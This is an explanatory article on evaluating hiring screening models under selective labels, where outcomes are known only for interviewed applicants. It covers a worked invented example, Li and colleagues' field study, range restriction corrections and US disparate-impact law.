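# Selective labels in hiring data: evaluating a screening model when only interviewed candidates have outcomes

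## The missing outcomes in a hiring process

Many employers use software to sort job applications. *Hiring as Exploration* (Li, Raymond and Bergman, 2025) cites a 2021 survey of employers in the United States, the United Kingdom and Germany in which 94% of respondents used an automated tool to filter or rank candidates. Some of these tools are screening models, which are statistical models that score applicants from their application data. The scores either inform a recruiter's choice of whom to interview or determine it. A firm considering a screening model usually wants to know whether the model would pick better candidates than its recruiters do.

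The firm's past hiring records show how an applicant did at interview only if recruiters interviewed that applicant. If the model favours someone the recruiters chose not to interview, the records contain no result for that person. Researchers call this the selective labels problem. In machine learning, a "label" is the outcome attached to a case, and labels are selective when an earlier decision determines which cases have them, here the recruiters' choice of whom to interview.

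### Where each outcome drops out

Each decision in a hiring process removes people from the data on later stages. Li and colleagues describe this process at a Fortune 500 company recruiting for jobs in consulting, financial analysis and data science. Their records cover 88,666 applications made between January 2016 and April 2019.

The hiring process starts when people submit résumés through the company's online portal, about 200 for each opening. The company then has data on every applicant's education, work history and referral status, but none on people who might have done the job well and never applied.

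The next step is the résumé screen. Recruiters, who are full-time human resources staff and never meet the applicants, decide whom to interview using only the information that came through the portal. They interviewed 5.4% of applicants. The rest went no further, so there is no record of whether they would have passed the interview, received an offer, accepted it or performed well in the job. This is by far the largest loss of information in the hiring process, and it happens at the step a screening model is supposed to improve.

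Candidates who passed the screen had a first interview, often built around a business case. Those who did well returned for interviews with their likely future colleagues. The hiring team then graded each candidate on a rubric and voted on whether to make an offer. About 1.1% of all applicants received one, or roughly one in five of those interviewed. The company therefore knew who passed and who failed only among the 5.4% of applicants it interviewed.

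Some candidates then declined their offers. Only 0.6% of applicants joined the company, and the records don't show which of the others would have accepted an offer. Data on job performance is even scarcer, since Li and colleagues had performance ratings and promotion records for only a small subset of the people hired. An analyst who wants to judge a screening model by how well its picks do the job therefore has data on well under 1% of applicants.

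Zhao and Wei (2026), in *From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents*, describe the outcomes that would have followed a rejection as structurally missing rather than zero. Their review of recruitment systems includes an audit of about 497,000 candidate-vacancy records from a seven-stage hiring pipeline. Even that data set lacked candidates' qualifications and their later outcomes with employers.

It also matters that different people make the decisions along the chain. Rambachan, Coston and Kennedy (2022), in *Robust Design and Evaluation of Predictive Algorithms under Unobserved Confounding*, make this point about lending, where a researcher may have a good model of how a bank decides to offer a loan but still find it hard to reason about why an applicant accepts it. Job offers raise the same difficulty. An outcome late in the chain, such as performance after a year, is missing for several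 reasons, and each needs its own explanation.

### Notation

Three symbols are enough to state the problem.

- **X** is the recorded information: everything about an applicant that is in the data available to the analyst. Statisticians call these variables covariates.
- **I** is the interview decision. It equals 1 if the recruiters interviewed the applicant and 0 if they did not.
- **Y** is the outcome. It equals 1 if the applicant would pass and receive an offer if interviewed, and 0 if not.

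Y is deliberately defined as what statisticians call a potential outcome, so every applicant has one, including those whose résumés a recruiter rejected. A rejected applicant either would have passed or would not have, but the firm doesn't know which because it sees Y only when I = 1.

Authors differ in how they record missing outcomes. Rambachan and colleagues define the outcome in the data as the selection decision multiplied by the true outcome, here I × Y, so anyone who wasn't interviewed gets a 0. *Inference on High Dimensional Selective Labeling Models* (2024) instead marks these cases "not observed". Both conventions work if the analyst remembers that the 0 is a placeholder.

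In practice, people do forget or ignore the missing outcomes. According to Li and colleagues, one common way to build a screening model is to set Y = 0 for all applicants without an interview, and another is to train the model to predict I, the recruiter's decision. They reject both because each confuses the decision with its quality. The same confusion would distort an evaluation. If every rejected applicant counts as a failure, a model is penalised whenever it favours someone the recruiters rejected, even if that person would have passed.

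The main measure of success in what follows is the hiring yield, the share of interviewed candidates who have the good outcome. For the recruiters this is E[Y | I = 1], the average of Y among the people they interviewed, which the firm can calculate directly. For the model it is the average of Y among the people the model would interview, but the firm observes Y only for those the recruiters also interviewed. Only Y is missing. X is available for everyone, so the firm can calculate exactly what share of the model's picks would be women, or graduates of a given kind of college, without any outcome data.

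### An invented example

A hypothetical firm has 1,000 applicants, 400 of type A and 600 of type B. The firm records only each applicant's type, so X is either A or B. The type could stand for anything on an application form, such as whether the person has worked in the industry before.

| | Type A | Type B | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applicants | 400 | 600 | 1,000 |
| Interviewed by recruiters | 160 | 60 | 220 |
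| Passed | 40 | 24 | 64 |
| Pass rate among those interviewed | 25% | 40% | 29.1% |
| Not interviewed, outcome unknown | 240 | 540 | 780 |
| Interviews under the proposed model | 40 | 180 | 220 |

The recruiters' yield is 64 out of 220, or 29.1%. A vendor proposes a model that would also select 220 people for interviews but would shift most places to type B, with 40 of type A and 180 of type B. The model picks at random within each type. The firm wants to know what the model's yield would be.

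Most of the outcomes needed to evaluate the model's picks are missing. The recruiters interviewed 40% of type A applicants and 10% of type B applicants, so outcomes would be known for about 16 of the model's 40 type A picks and about 18 of its 180 type B picks. That is about 34 of 220 picks. The other 186 or so were never interviewed, and about 162 of them are type B.

### Why the interviewed are not a random sample

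Recruiters interview the applicants who seem more promising than the rest. If they had chosen at random instead, the 220 interviewed candidates would be a fair sample of the 1,000 applicants, and their results would be a good guide to everyone else's. Choosing by apparent promise can make the interviewed group differ from the other applicants in two ways.

The first difference is in applicant type, which the firm has recorded for all 1,000 applicants. Type A applicants are 40% of the pool but 73% of the people interviewed. Since they pass less often, the interviewed group makes the pool look weaker than its mix of types would suggest. An analyst can use the recorded types to correct this imbalance. If the interviewed candidates of each type are representative of their type, the pass rate for the whole pool would be 0.4 × 25% + 0.6 × 40% = 34%, compared with the 29.1% in the records.

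The second difference is in unobservables, the facts that influenced the interview decision but are not in the analyst's data. In an example from the firm Li and colleagues studied, the data describe an applicant's education by type of degree, major and rank of institution, but a recruiter reading the résumé can see whether the person went to the University of Wisconsin or the University of Michigan. If details like that helped the recruiters choose 60 people out of 600, and also help predict who passes, the 60 may not be representative of type B.

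The arithmetic for type B shows where the correction runs out:

pass rate of all type B applicants = 0.10 × 40% + 0.90 × (pass rate of the 540 without an interview)

The firm's records supply every number in this expression except the last. If the 540 would also pass at 40%, the rate for type B is 40%. If the recruiters picked the stronger applicants and the 540 would pass at only 20%, the rate is 22%. The records look identical in both cases. Collecting the same data on ten times as many applicants would give a more precise figure for the interviewed tenth but still no figure for the rest.

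To fill in the last number, the analyst has to assume something. The usual assumption is that there is no selection on unobservables: among applicants with the same recorded information, those interviewed and those not interviewed would have had the same average outcome. In symbols,

E[Y | X, I = 1] = E[Y | X, I = 0].

*Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) can give a single answer under an assumption of this kind, provided that every kind of applicant had some chance of selection. If the decision-maker may have acted on information outside the data, the paper can give only a range.

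The pass rates in the example are a little suspicious. The recruiters interviewed type B applicants a quarter as often as type A, yet the type B candidates they interviewed passed more often. The recruiters may underrate type B, or they may have set a higher bar for type B and interviewed only its strongest applicants. In *Bias In, Bias Out?*, Rambachan and Roth (2019) analyse a hiring manager who demands higher predicted productivity from African American applicants than from white ones. Fewer African Americans then enter the training data, and the more biased the manager is, the higher the productivity an algorithm predicts for the group. In the invented data, a higher bar based on something other than type would have a similar effect and would account for some of the 40%.

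Unobservables can also include things that are unrelated to performance or that predict worse performance. If recruiters gave weight to those, the 540 could be as good as the 60 or better.

The same gap affects how a model learns as well as how a firm tests it. Li and colleagues imagine a model that would select 50 theatre majors for interviews when the recruiters interviewed only five. If those five were better than the other 45 in ways the data do not capture, a model that learns from their results will overestimate theatre majors and select too many of them.

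### Where the problem comes from

Personnel psychologists knew a version of this problem, which they call range restriction, long before anyone used machine learning in hiring. An organisation that wants to know whether a test predicts job performance can usually compare scores with performance only among the people it hired, and those people tend to have similar, high scores. *Range Restriction Adjustments in the Prediction of Military Job Performance* (Dunbar and Linn, 1991) illustrates the effect with 5,000 simulated cases in which the correlation between test and performance is .60. When only the top half of test scores is kept, the correlation drops to about .40, although the test is as informative as before. In 1903, Karl Pearson published formulas for correcting such correlations.

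Range restriction can also change which of two predictors looks better. In another of Dunbar and Linn's illustrations, the score that the organisation used for selection correlates .50 with performance in the full population, and a second measure correlates .45. Among the top 30% on the selection score, the correlations fall to .29 and .33. The better predictor now looks worse because the organisation selected on it. Comparing recruiters with a new model carries a similar risk if the comparison uses only candidates the recruiters chose.

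Economists encountered this problem when studying wages. Heckman (1977), in *Sample Selection Bias As a Specification Error*, a working paper that *Econometrica* published in 1979, considers samples in which some people's outcomes are missing for reasons that may be related to the outcome. For example, a researcher sees a woman's wage only if she has a job. Having children affects whether she takes one, so children can appear to affect wages in the sample even if they don't. Similarly, a résumé feature that affects only whether a recruiter offers an interview can appear to predict success or failure among the people interviewed.

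Heckman showed that missing outcomes have the same effect as leaving a variable out of the regression. That variable is the average of the unobserved influences on the outcome among the people selected. If the unobserved influences on selection are independent of those on the outcome, omitting the variable causes no bias, and the missing cases only reduce precision. If they are related, the estimates are generally biased. To correct this, Heckman estimated the omitted variable from a model of who enters the sample, assuming that the unobserved influences follow a normal distribution.

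The name "selective labels" is much more recent. Lakkaraju and colleagues (2017), in *The Selective Labels Problem*, used it for bail decisions, where a court learns whether a defendant would fail to appear only if the judge releases that defendant. They also proposed using differences between decision-makers to test models. De-Arteaga and colleagues (2018), in *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency*, credit both Lakkaraju and colleagues and a 2017 paper by Kleinberg and colleagues with formally stating the problem. Researchers have since studied the same structure in lending, medical testing, child protection and tax audits. D’Amour (2025), in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, describes the common difficulty that the evaluation data come from the decision system that the new one is meant to improve.

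The difficulty remains with large language models. Castleman, Shen and colleagues (2026) note in *Measuring Validity in LLM-based Resume Screening* that earlier tests of these models as résumé screeners measured accuracy by agreement with human ratings or by overlap with people employers had already hired. Human decision-makers can be wrong or biased, so a model can score well on these tests by repeating their mistakes.

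## Choosing the outcome, the applicants and the comparison

A test that rewards a model for agreeing with past recruiters assumes that those recruiters could recognize good candidates. A firm that doubts this has to define a good candidate itself, choose which applicants the test should cover, and decide how to compare the model with the recruiters. These choices come before any estimation and affect how many of the outcomes the firm needs are missing.

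### Which outcome to use

The outcome in the invented example is whether a candidate passes the interview and receives an offer. This is the most plentiful outcome, since the firm learns it for everyone it interviews. Li and colleagues mainly used a narrower outcome, whether a candidate received an offer and accepted it. The company wanted to fill vacancies, and about 90% of its interviews, which took skilled employees away from other work, did not lead to a hire.

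Counting only accepted offers can change the comparison. Suppose that in the example 30 of the 40 type A candidates with offers accept, but only 12 of the 24 type B candidates do, perhaps because they have better offers elsewhere. The share of interviews that end in a hire is then 18.8% for type A and 20% for type B. Type B's lead has shrunk from 15 points to about one, although the interviewers' opinions haven't changed. Hires are the better outcome for a firm that mainly wants to fill vacancies. If it wants to know whether the model finds people it would like to hire, offers are better, since a refusal may only reflect the salary or the location. Li and colleagues tried both outcomes and estimated that their models did better than the recruiters on each.

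Job performance and retention matter more to most employers, but the firm sees them for far fewer people. Li and colleagues' training data covered nearly 49,000 applicants, of whom 296 had performance ratings. To analyze performance, they used 180 hires with a mid-year rating and 233 with promotion records. Among the 180, those whose applications most resembled recruiters' usual choices were less likely to receive a top rating. Top ratings were positively related to scores from a model trained on offers but had no clear relationship with scores from a model trained on hires.

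These results don't prove that recruiters favoured the wrong people. Everyone in the group had passed the résumé screen and the interviews and accepted the job. People hired despite a weak résumé probably impressed the interviewers in other ways, which people with strong résumés may not have needed to do. A résumé feature can therefore predict worse performance among hires even if it predicts better performance among all applicants. Li and colleagues warn that selection into this small group may be strong. They conclude only that they found no evidence of recruiters passing over likely hires to get better performers.

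### Outcomes that depend on someone's judgement

An interview result is partly the interviewers' opinion. At the company Li and colleagues studied, hiring teams graded candidates on technical skills, communication and cultural fit. If interviewers underrate a group, fewer of its members pass, and a model that accurately predicts who passes will reproduce the error. Managers' performance ratings can be biased in the same way. Li and colleagues accept this limit and interpret their results as evidence about whether a model can improve hiring by the company's own standards.

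Filling in the missing outcomes would not solve this problem. Even if the hypothetical firm interviewed all 1,000 applicants, every result would still depend on an interviewer's judgement.

*Leveraging Expert Consistency to Improve Algorithmic Decision Support* (De-Arteaga, Jeanselme and colleagues, 2021) discusses the gap between the recorded outcome and what the decision-maker wants to achieve. Its evidence comes from a child-abuse hotline, where call workers decide which reports to investigate. The existing models predict whether the authorities will remove a child from the home, but call workers care about risk more broadly, including cases where a family needs help but the child can stay. The study found cases that the workers treated as high risk but whose risk the models missed.

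Employers also have several goals. Li and colleagues mention finding an exceptional performer and avoiding someone who would harm a team, and an interview pass or fail measures neither well. De-Arteaga and colleagues add that a decision can change the outcome being predicted, as when a social worker's visit makes a child safer. Similarly, a new employee's performance depends partly on the training and the manager the firm provides.

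Using interview success as the target may have another drawback. *Algorithmic Hiring and Diversity* (Parasurama and Ipeirotis, 2025) analyses a process in which an algorithm shortlists applicants and a hiring manager chooses from the shortlist. Each has an imperfect measure of an applicant's true quality. If the two measures are closely correlated, the manager's assessment adds little to the algorithm's. If the accuracy of each measure is held fixed, the expected quality of hires falls as the correlation rises, up to a limit that depends on the two accuracies. Training the algorithm on managers' decisions makes the correlation as high as possible.

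A model trained to predict interview success could therefore reduce failed interviews without producing the best possible hires. Parasurama and Ipeirotis derived this result from a mathematical model with normally distributed scores and did not test it against the later performance of real employees. It is still a reason to check performance data, however scarce, before treating a higher interview yield as proof of better hiring.

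### Which applicants to include

The widest population is everyone who applied. It is the right group if the firm wants to know how many good applicants its process overlooks, but it may include people the firm could not hire under any screening method. For example, all the jobs in Li and colleagues' data require a bachelor's degree, so applicants who lack one are ineligible, and the firm can leave them out without guessing how their interviews would have gone.

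The requirement must be one the company actually insists on. The same company prefers applicants with a master's degree or a science or engineering major, but requires neither. If an analyst excluded applicants without these qualifications, the evaluation would assume that the preference is correct, when a screening model might show that it is wrong.

A narrower population is the applicants the model would pick. This is enough to estimate the model's yield, and it leaves fewer missing outcomes to deal with. In the example, 780 of the 1,000 applicants have no outcome, but only about 186 of them are among the model's picks. The firm needs to know how the other 594 or so would have done only if it wants to judge the ranking of the whole pool.

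The timing of the applications matters too. Li and colleagues trained their first models on people who applied in 2016 and 2017, then used them to select from the 39,947 who applied from January 2018 to April 2019. They split the data by date rather than at random because a firm would also train a model on past applicants and use it on later ones.

### Which measure to compare

Several measures of success are in common use, and they differ in how much they depend on missing outcomes.

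| Measure | For the recruiters | For the model |
|---|---|---|
| Yield at a fixed number of interviews | Known | Partly missing |
| Ranking accuracy among all applicants | Partly missing | Partly missing |
| Share of good applicants missed | Partly missing | Partly missing |
| Yield where model and recruiters disagree | Known | Entirely missing |
| Selection rates by group | Known | Known |

**Yield at a fixed number of interviews** is usually the most useful measure for a firm with a set interviewing budget. The model and the recruiters must select the same number of applicants, because a more selective process can raise its yield while finding fewer successful candidates. If the recruiters in the example had interviewed only their 60 type B candidates, their yield would have risen from 29.1% to 40%, but they would have found 24 successful candidates instead of 64. Li and colleagues had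 their models select as many applicants each month as the recruiters had interviewed.

If the number of interviews can change, the firm also needs to know what an interview costs. Li and colleagues define the payoff from an interview as Y minus its cost, c. When an interview costs 0.2 of the value of a successful candidate, the recruiters' 220 interviews are worth 64 − 44 = 20, and the 60 type B interviews alone are worth 24 − 12 = 12. At a cost of 0.3, they are worth −2 and 6, so the firm does better with only the type B interviews.

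**Ranking accuracy** is often reported as the AUC (area under the curve), the probability that a randomly chosen success has a higher score than a randomly chosen failure, with ties counting as half. Random scores give an AUC of 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. Li and colleagues' initial model had an AUC of 0.64, so among interviewed applicants, it ranked someone who was hired above someone who was not 64% of the time.

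The proposed model in the example ranks type B above type A. Among the 220 interviewed candidates, 64 passed and 156 failed, which makes 64 × 156 = 9,984 pairs of one success and one failure. In 2,880 pairs the success is type B and the failure type A, so the model has them in the right order. In another 5,664 both are the same type and tie. The AUC is therefore

(2,880 + ½ × 5,664) / 9,984 = 0.57.

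That figure applies only to the people the recruiters interviewed. If the other applicants of each type would pass at the same rate as those interviewed, the AUC for the whole pool is 0.58. If the 540 type B applicants without an interview would pass at only 20%, while type A applicants would still pass at 25%, the AUC is 0.48, slightly worse than a random ranking.

The choice of population can also change the AUC without making the model more or less useful. Suppose the firm adds 1,000 ineligible applicants who would all fail and whom the model ranks last. The AUC rises from 0.58 to 0.83, although the model is no better at choosing among the people the firm could hire. The AUC also depends on how the model ranks applicants far down the list, which doesn't matter to a firm that interviews only the top 5%.

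**The share of good applicants missed** depends on the outcomes of applicants who weren't interviewed, even when it is calculated for the recruiters' own decisions. The recruiters found 64 people who would pass. If the applicants they turned down would pass at the same rates as interviewed candidates of their type, they missed another 276, or 81% of all good applicants. If the 540 type B applicants would pass at 20% instead, they missed 72%. Part of this loss is due to the interviewing budget, since even a perfect screen would miss 35% with 340 good applicants and 220 interviews.

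**The yield where model and recruiters disagree** isolates the effect of switching from the recruiters' choices to the model's. Candidates whom both would interview add equally to both yields, so they don't affect the difference. In the example, the model and the recruiters would agree on about 34 people. The recruiters alone chose about 186, of whom roughly 53, or 28.4%, passed. The model would replace them with 186 others, for whom the firm has no outcomes, and would have the higher yield if more than 28.4% of those would pass.

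A screening model and recruiters can often disagree. Li and colleagues listed the top half of interviewed candidates according to their model and the top half according to an estimate of the recruiters' preferences, and only 37% of the selected candidates were on both lists.

### Selection rates and employment law

Selection rates by group can be calculated without outcome data. If types A and B were demographic groups, the recruiters' interview rates would be 40% and 10%, and the model's would be 10% and 30%. Li and colleagues could also compare the make-up of the selected groups without outcome data. Black and Hispanic applicants were 9.4% of the people the recruiters interviewed, but they would have been 4.2% of those chosen by a conventional model and 24.3% of those chosen by a model that gave extra weight to applicants unlike those it already had results for.

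US employment law uses both selection rates and evidence about the job. National Law Review's *The EEOC's Regulatory Agenda* (2026) explains that under Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964, a plaintiff can challenge a selection procedure that has a disparate impact on a group. The employer then has to prove that the procedure is job-related and consistent with business necessity. An employer that tries to prove this by showing that its model predicts performance still has no outcomes for the applicants it didn't interview.

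Federal guidance on such proof was changing in 2026. The Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures, which federal agencies adopted in 1978, set out how to validate a selection procedure. In June 2026 the Justice Department issued an opinion that the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission's (EEOC's) disparate-impact guidelines are unconstitutional. The Office of Personnel Management later removed the Uniform Guidelines from its own hiring rules but kept the requirement that selection be job-related. The EEOC planned to rescind its interpretive guidelines starting in January 2027, and Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance* reports that the agency's proposal has gone to the White House for review.

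Rescinding the guidelines leaves Title VII in force. According to the National Law Review, private plaintiffs and state agencies can still enforce its disparate-impact provisions, and a growing number of jurisdictions require bias audits of automated hiring tools.

### Two labelling shortcuts

Li and colleagues reject two shortcuts that seem to solve the problem of missing outcomes, arguing that both confuse a decision with its quality. One is to train the model to predict the recruiter's decision (I). Parasurama and Ipeirotis say that firms typically do this because the data are available. They give the example of LinkedIn Recruiter, whose recommendation algorithm learns from recruiters' decisions because LinkedIn cannot see how candidates later perform.

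In the invented data, such a model would score type A at 40% and type B at 10%, the recruiters' interview rates. It would look accurate because its AUC for predicting who gets an interview is 0.71, but its AUC for predicting who passes among those interviewed is 0.43, worse than chance. Real data also show that recruiters' decisions can be easier to predict than the outcomes of the candidates they select. Li and colleagues obtained an AUC of 0.77 for interview decisions and 0.64 for hiring among interviewed candidates. Parasurama and Ipeirotis, using almost 800,000 applications to eight technology companies, obtained 0.83 for the initial screen and 0.68 for hiring managers' decisions about the people who passed it. A firm whose vendor reports a high AUC should therefore ask whether the model predicts recruiters' decisions or the selected candidates' outcomes.

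The other shortcut is to set Y = 0 for everyone the recruiters did not interview. The apparent success rates then become

- type A: 40/400 = 10%
- type B: 24/600 = 4%.

Among interviewed candidates the rates were 25% and 40%, so the order has reversed. Each new figure is the interview rate multiplied by the pass rate, which is 0.40 × 0.25 for type A and 0.10 × 0.40 for type B. Type B's figure is lower because recruiters interviewed a much smaller share of its members. These numbers would be useful for forecasting how many offers the current process will produce from each group, but they don't measure how likely an applicant is to pass if interviewed.

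Li and colleagues also cite work by Rambachan and Roth showing that models built with either shortcut tend to be more biased against racial minorities. If recruiters set a higher bar for a group, fewer of its members get interviews, and both shortcuts count this against the whole group.

Coding missing outcomes as failures does even more damage when a firm uses it to test a model. The firm would count about 11 successes among the proposed model's 220 picks, a yield of 5.1% compared with the recruiters' 29.1%. A model trained on outcomes coded this way may still be useful, and the economist Bo Cowgill tested one in a field experiment, but the test has to use real outcomes.

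Li and colleagues trained their own hiring models only on interviewed candidates, whose outcomes they knew. This avoids both shortcuts, but the models could still misjudge applicants whom recruiters turned down, as with the theatre majors.

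## Testing a model on interviewed candidates alone

The simplest test of a screening model uses the applicants whose outcomes the firm already has. An analyst scores past interviewees with the model and checks whether those with high scores passed more often than those with low scores. This requires no new interviews and no assumptions about missing outcomes if the firm only wants to know about people it interviewed.

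The analyst has to keep these people out of the training data, because a flexible model can partly memorize the outcomes it was trained on. The scores must also be based only on information the recruiters had at the résumé screen. A model that used notes from the first interview might predict offers very well, but it could not help anyone decide whom to interview.

In the invented example, the proposed model ranks type B above type A, and interviewed type B candidates passed more often, at 40% against 25%. The model narrowly passes the test, because the 15-point gap has a 95% margin of error of about 14 points with only 60 and 160 people in the two groups.

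### Building a score for the recruiters

Comparing the model with the recruiters is harder, because the recruiters chose to interview everyone in the test. The analyst needs to know which interviewees the recruiters liked most, and firms rarely record that.

Li and colleagues trained a model on all 48,719 applicants from 2016 and 2017 to predict whether recruiters would interview someone. Its prediction, which they call the human score, measures how closely someone resembles the applicants recruiters usually choose. Their hiring model used the same statistical technique but learned from the results of the 2,617 applicants who had interviews.

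Li and colleagues then applied both scores to the 2,275 later applicants who had interviews, about 10% of whom the company hired. After every 100 applicants, they retrained the hiring model, adding the results of those whom both the model and the recruiters had selected.

Candidates whom the hiring model scored highly were more likely to get the job. The human score had almost no relationship with hiring, and what relationship there was ran slightly the wrong way. Li and colleagues also took the top 25%, 50% and 75% of interviewees on each score and looked at the candidates who made only one of the two lists. They summarize the results as hiring rates of 17–20% for the model's picks and 5–8% for the human score's. The rates at each cutoff were:

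| Share of interviewees selected | On both lists | Human score only | Model only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top 25% | 18.5% | 6.8% | 17.8% |
| Top 50% | 11.0% | 7.5% | 16.7% |
| Top 75% | 10.3% | 4.7% | 18.7% |

Their model that gave extra weight to unfamiliar kinds of applicant beat the human score by similar margins.

These gaps are too large to be explained by chance. In the top-half comparison, the published percentages imply that each list had about 520 candidates that the other did not. Of these, the company hired about 87 from the model's list and about 39 from the human score's list, a difference of nine percentage points with a margin of error of about four.

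The difference between the full lists is smaller because they had about 620 candidates in common. With those candidates included, the hiring yield was about 13.6% for the model's top half and about 9.4% for the human score's. Picking half the interviewees at random would have given about 10%, so within this group only the model did better than random selection.

However, the human score is an imperfect stand-in for the recruiters because it can reflect only their use of recorded information. If a recruiter noticed something promising on a résumé that the data left out, the score does not reflect it.

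### Why good recruiters can look bad

Li and colleagues raise a more serious objection to their own test. The recruiters may have been good at rejecting weak applicants before the interview, but the test includes only candidates who were interviewed. Among those candidates, the recruiters' preferences might predict very little.

The invented data show how badly this could mislead a firm. Suppose 500 of the 1,000 applicants have no chance of passing, and the recruiters can recognize them from details missing from the data. About 36 of the 500 are type A and 464 are type B. The recruiters reject all of them and choose 220 of the others at random. If 25% of the remaining type A applicants and 40% of the remaining type B applicants would pass, the firm would have exactly the records in the example.

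These recruiters achieve a yield of 29.1%, about twice the roughly 14.5% that choosing at random from the whole pool would give. Yet a human score built from the firm's data would rank type A candidates first, and those candidates passed less often, so the recruiters' apparent preferences would look worse than random choice.

The proposed model would look better than the recruiters in this test but do far worse in practice. Because it uses only an applicant's type, it would fill many of its places with type B applicants who have no chance of success, and its yield would be about 11.6%.

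This is an extreme case, and recruiters with so much private information may be rare. But the firm could not rule it out by studying its interviewees more closely. Li and colleagues therefore used two further methods, which draw on applicants who were not interviewed and on differences between recruiters.

### Counting only the candidates both would choose

A firm might instead look up the outcomes of the model's own picks, wherever it has them, and treat the result as the model's yield. In the example, the expected overlap with the recruiters' choices is 16 type A and 18 type B candidates. Their yield is

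(16 × 25% + 18 × 40%) / 34 = 11.2 / 34 = 32.9%.

This is higher than the recruiters' 29.1%, but it doesn't show that the model is better. The recruiters had also approved all 34 candidates, so the figure is the yield from people whom both the model and the recruiters would choose. The model would make most of its choices without the recruiters.

The overlap also underrepresents type B, which makes up 82% of the model's picks but only 53% of the 34, because the recruiters interviewed so few type B applicants. The overlap calculation gives 32.9% whether or not interviewed candidates are representative of their type. If they are, that figure is therefore too low. If the recruiters had instead screened out the hopeless applicants as described above, it is far too high, since the model's real yield would be 11.6%.

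### Correcting for a narrow range of scores

Testing a model only on interviewed candidates can also make it look worse than it is. Their scores often vary less than those of all applicants, and this range restriction weakens the correlation between score and outcome.

The standard correction applies when the employer selected people directly on the score. Let r be the correlation between score and performance among those selected. Let U be the standard deviation of scores among all applicants divided by the standard deviation among those selected. The estimated correlation for all applicants is

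R = rU / √(1 − r² + r²U²).

The formula comes from fitting a straight line of performance on score in the selected group and extending it to all applicants. If score and performance are measured in units of their standard deviations in the selected group, the line has slope r, and the variance of performance around it is 1 − r². The standard deviation of scores is U times as large among all applicants, so the part of performance that the line predicts has a standard deviation of rU. The total variance of performance is then r²U² + 1 − r², and R is rU divided by the square root of that variance.

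Dunbar and Linn's simulated cases provide a check. The correlation was .60 among everyone and about .40 in the top half of test scores. Selecting the top half of a normal distribution reduces the standard deviation to about .60 of its original size, so U is 1.67. The formula gives

R = (.40 × 1.67) / √(1 − .16 + .44) = .59,

which is almost exactly right.

It works there because the simulated data meet its two main assumptions. One is linearity, meaning that each extra point of score adds the same amount to expected performance, even at scores the employer never accepted. The other is constant spread, meaning that performance varies around the line by the same amount at every score. In simulations at Amazon, Bakhos, Elíasdóttir and colleagues found that the traditional corrections can be too high or too low when these assumptions fail (*Inverse Propensity Weighting for evaluating employee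 assessments*).

A pass or fail outcome does not fit these assumptions well. When US Army Air Forces psychologists tried the formula on artificial pass/fail data during the Second World War, its answers were consistently too low, by 20% in the most extreme case. They also worried that "passing" might not mean the same thing in a selected group. Even as the quality of trainees rose, flying schools were under pressure to fail a set proportion, and instructors may have begun failing people for reasons other than ability. An interview panel with a fixed number of offers to make could behave similarly.

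Recruiters chose whom to interview on their own judgement, and the model's score may not have existed at the time. Psychologists call selection on something other than the score being tested indirect range restriction. Pearson's formulas cover this case too, but the analyst needs a measure of whatever the employer selected on, and firms usually have no record of what their recruiters thought of each résumé.

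In the invented data, the correlation between being type B and passing is .15 among interviewed candidates. Type varies slightly more among all applicants, with a U of 1.10, and the direct formula raises the correlation to .16. If the recruiters had recognized and rejected the 500 hopeless applicants, the true correlation in the pool would be −.19, and the correction would have moved the estimate farther from the true value.

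### The dispute over excessive correction

Psychologists have relied heavily on these corrections when combining studies of selection tests, and since 2021 they have debated whether they overcorrected. Sackett, Zhang and colleagues argued in *Revisiting Meta-Analytic Estimates of Validity in Personnel Selection* (2021) that faulty corrections had made many well-known estimates of how well tests predict job performance too high.

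The argument depends on how researchers collected the data. In a predictive study, applicants take a test and the researcher later measures the performance of those the employer hired. In a concurrent study, current employees take the test. The employer hired them before they took it and so could not have used their scores, which means any restriction in the range of their scores is indirect.

Indirect restriction is usually mild. If an employer selects half its applicants directly on a test, the standard deviation of test scores among those selected falls to about 60% of its original size (U = 1.67). If it instead selects them on something that correlates .50 or less with the test, such as an interview, the standard deviation stays at about 90% or higher, unless the employer takes fewer than one applicant in ten. Sackett and colleagues found no correlation much above .50 between different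 kinds of selection method in the reviews they examined.

However, researchers often calculated U from the few predictive studies that reported it and applied it to every study. One review of cognitive ability tests in Europe covered 120 studies and had estimates of U for 20 of them, averaging 1.61. About 78% of the studies had tested current employees. Correcting all 120 for range restriction and for errors in measuring performance raised the average correlation from .29 to .62.

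Some researchers had no measured U and estimated it from the share of applicants hired. This assumes that the employer selected only on the test. Sackett and colleagues checked this assumption against SAT scores at 174 US colleges, which made offers to 62% of applicants on average. Selecting on SAT scores alone at that rate would give a U of 1.54, but the actual average was 1.2.

The same mistake would be larger at a company that interviews 5.4% of applicants, like the one Li and colleagues studied. If the recruiters had selected purely on a normally distributed model score, U would be about 2.7, and the formula would raise a correlation of .10 among interviewees to .26. If they had instead selected on their own judgement, and it correlated .50 with the score, U would be about 1.13 and the formula would raise the correlation to .11.

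Sackett and colleagues recommended not correcting estimates from concurrent studies unless the researcher has credible information about the applicants. Their revised estimates were typically .10 to .20 lower than earlier ones. They still considered the tests useful, and found that structured interviews were the best predictor.

Oh, Le and Roth (2023) challenged this advice in *Revisiting Sackett et al.'s (2022) Rationale Behind Their Recommendation*, disputing how rare severe restriction is in concurrent studies. Employers sometimes retest staff on the tool used to hire them, or on a close variant, and restriction can then be substantial. Sackett, Zhang and colleagues (2023) drew further criticism with *Revisiting the design of selection systems in light of new findings*, which set out what the lower estimates meant for employers. Some critics argued that tests show similar correlations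 in predictive and concurrent studies, which would suggest similar amounts of restriction.

Sackett, Berry and colleagues answered in *A reply to commentaries on “Revisiting the design of selection systems”* that what matters is whether the employer used the test to select people. They cited a 1984 review in which the average correlation for cognitive tests was .34 in concurrent studies, .30 in predictive studies where the employer ignored the test, and .26 in those where the employer used it to hire. We would expect this order if direct selection restricts scores most, although the studies may have differed in other ways.

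The two sides also disagree about an influential 1983 estimate that cognitive ability correlates .51 with job performance. It used a U of about 1.5, from older studies of a US government aptitude test. Sackett and colleagues repeated the analysis on newer studies covering about 38,000 people. They reduced the spread of the pooled scores by 10%, because applicants for a single job vary less than workers in general, and estimated that applicants' scores were only 6% more spread out than employees' (a U of 1.06). The newer data make the large correction hard to defend as a general rule, but they come from one test and don't show how much restriction there is elsewhere.

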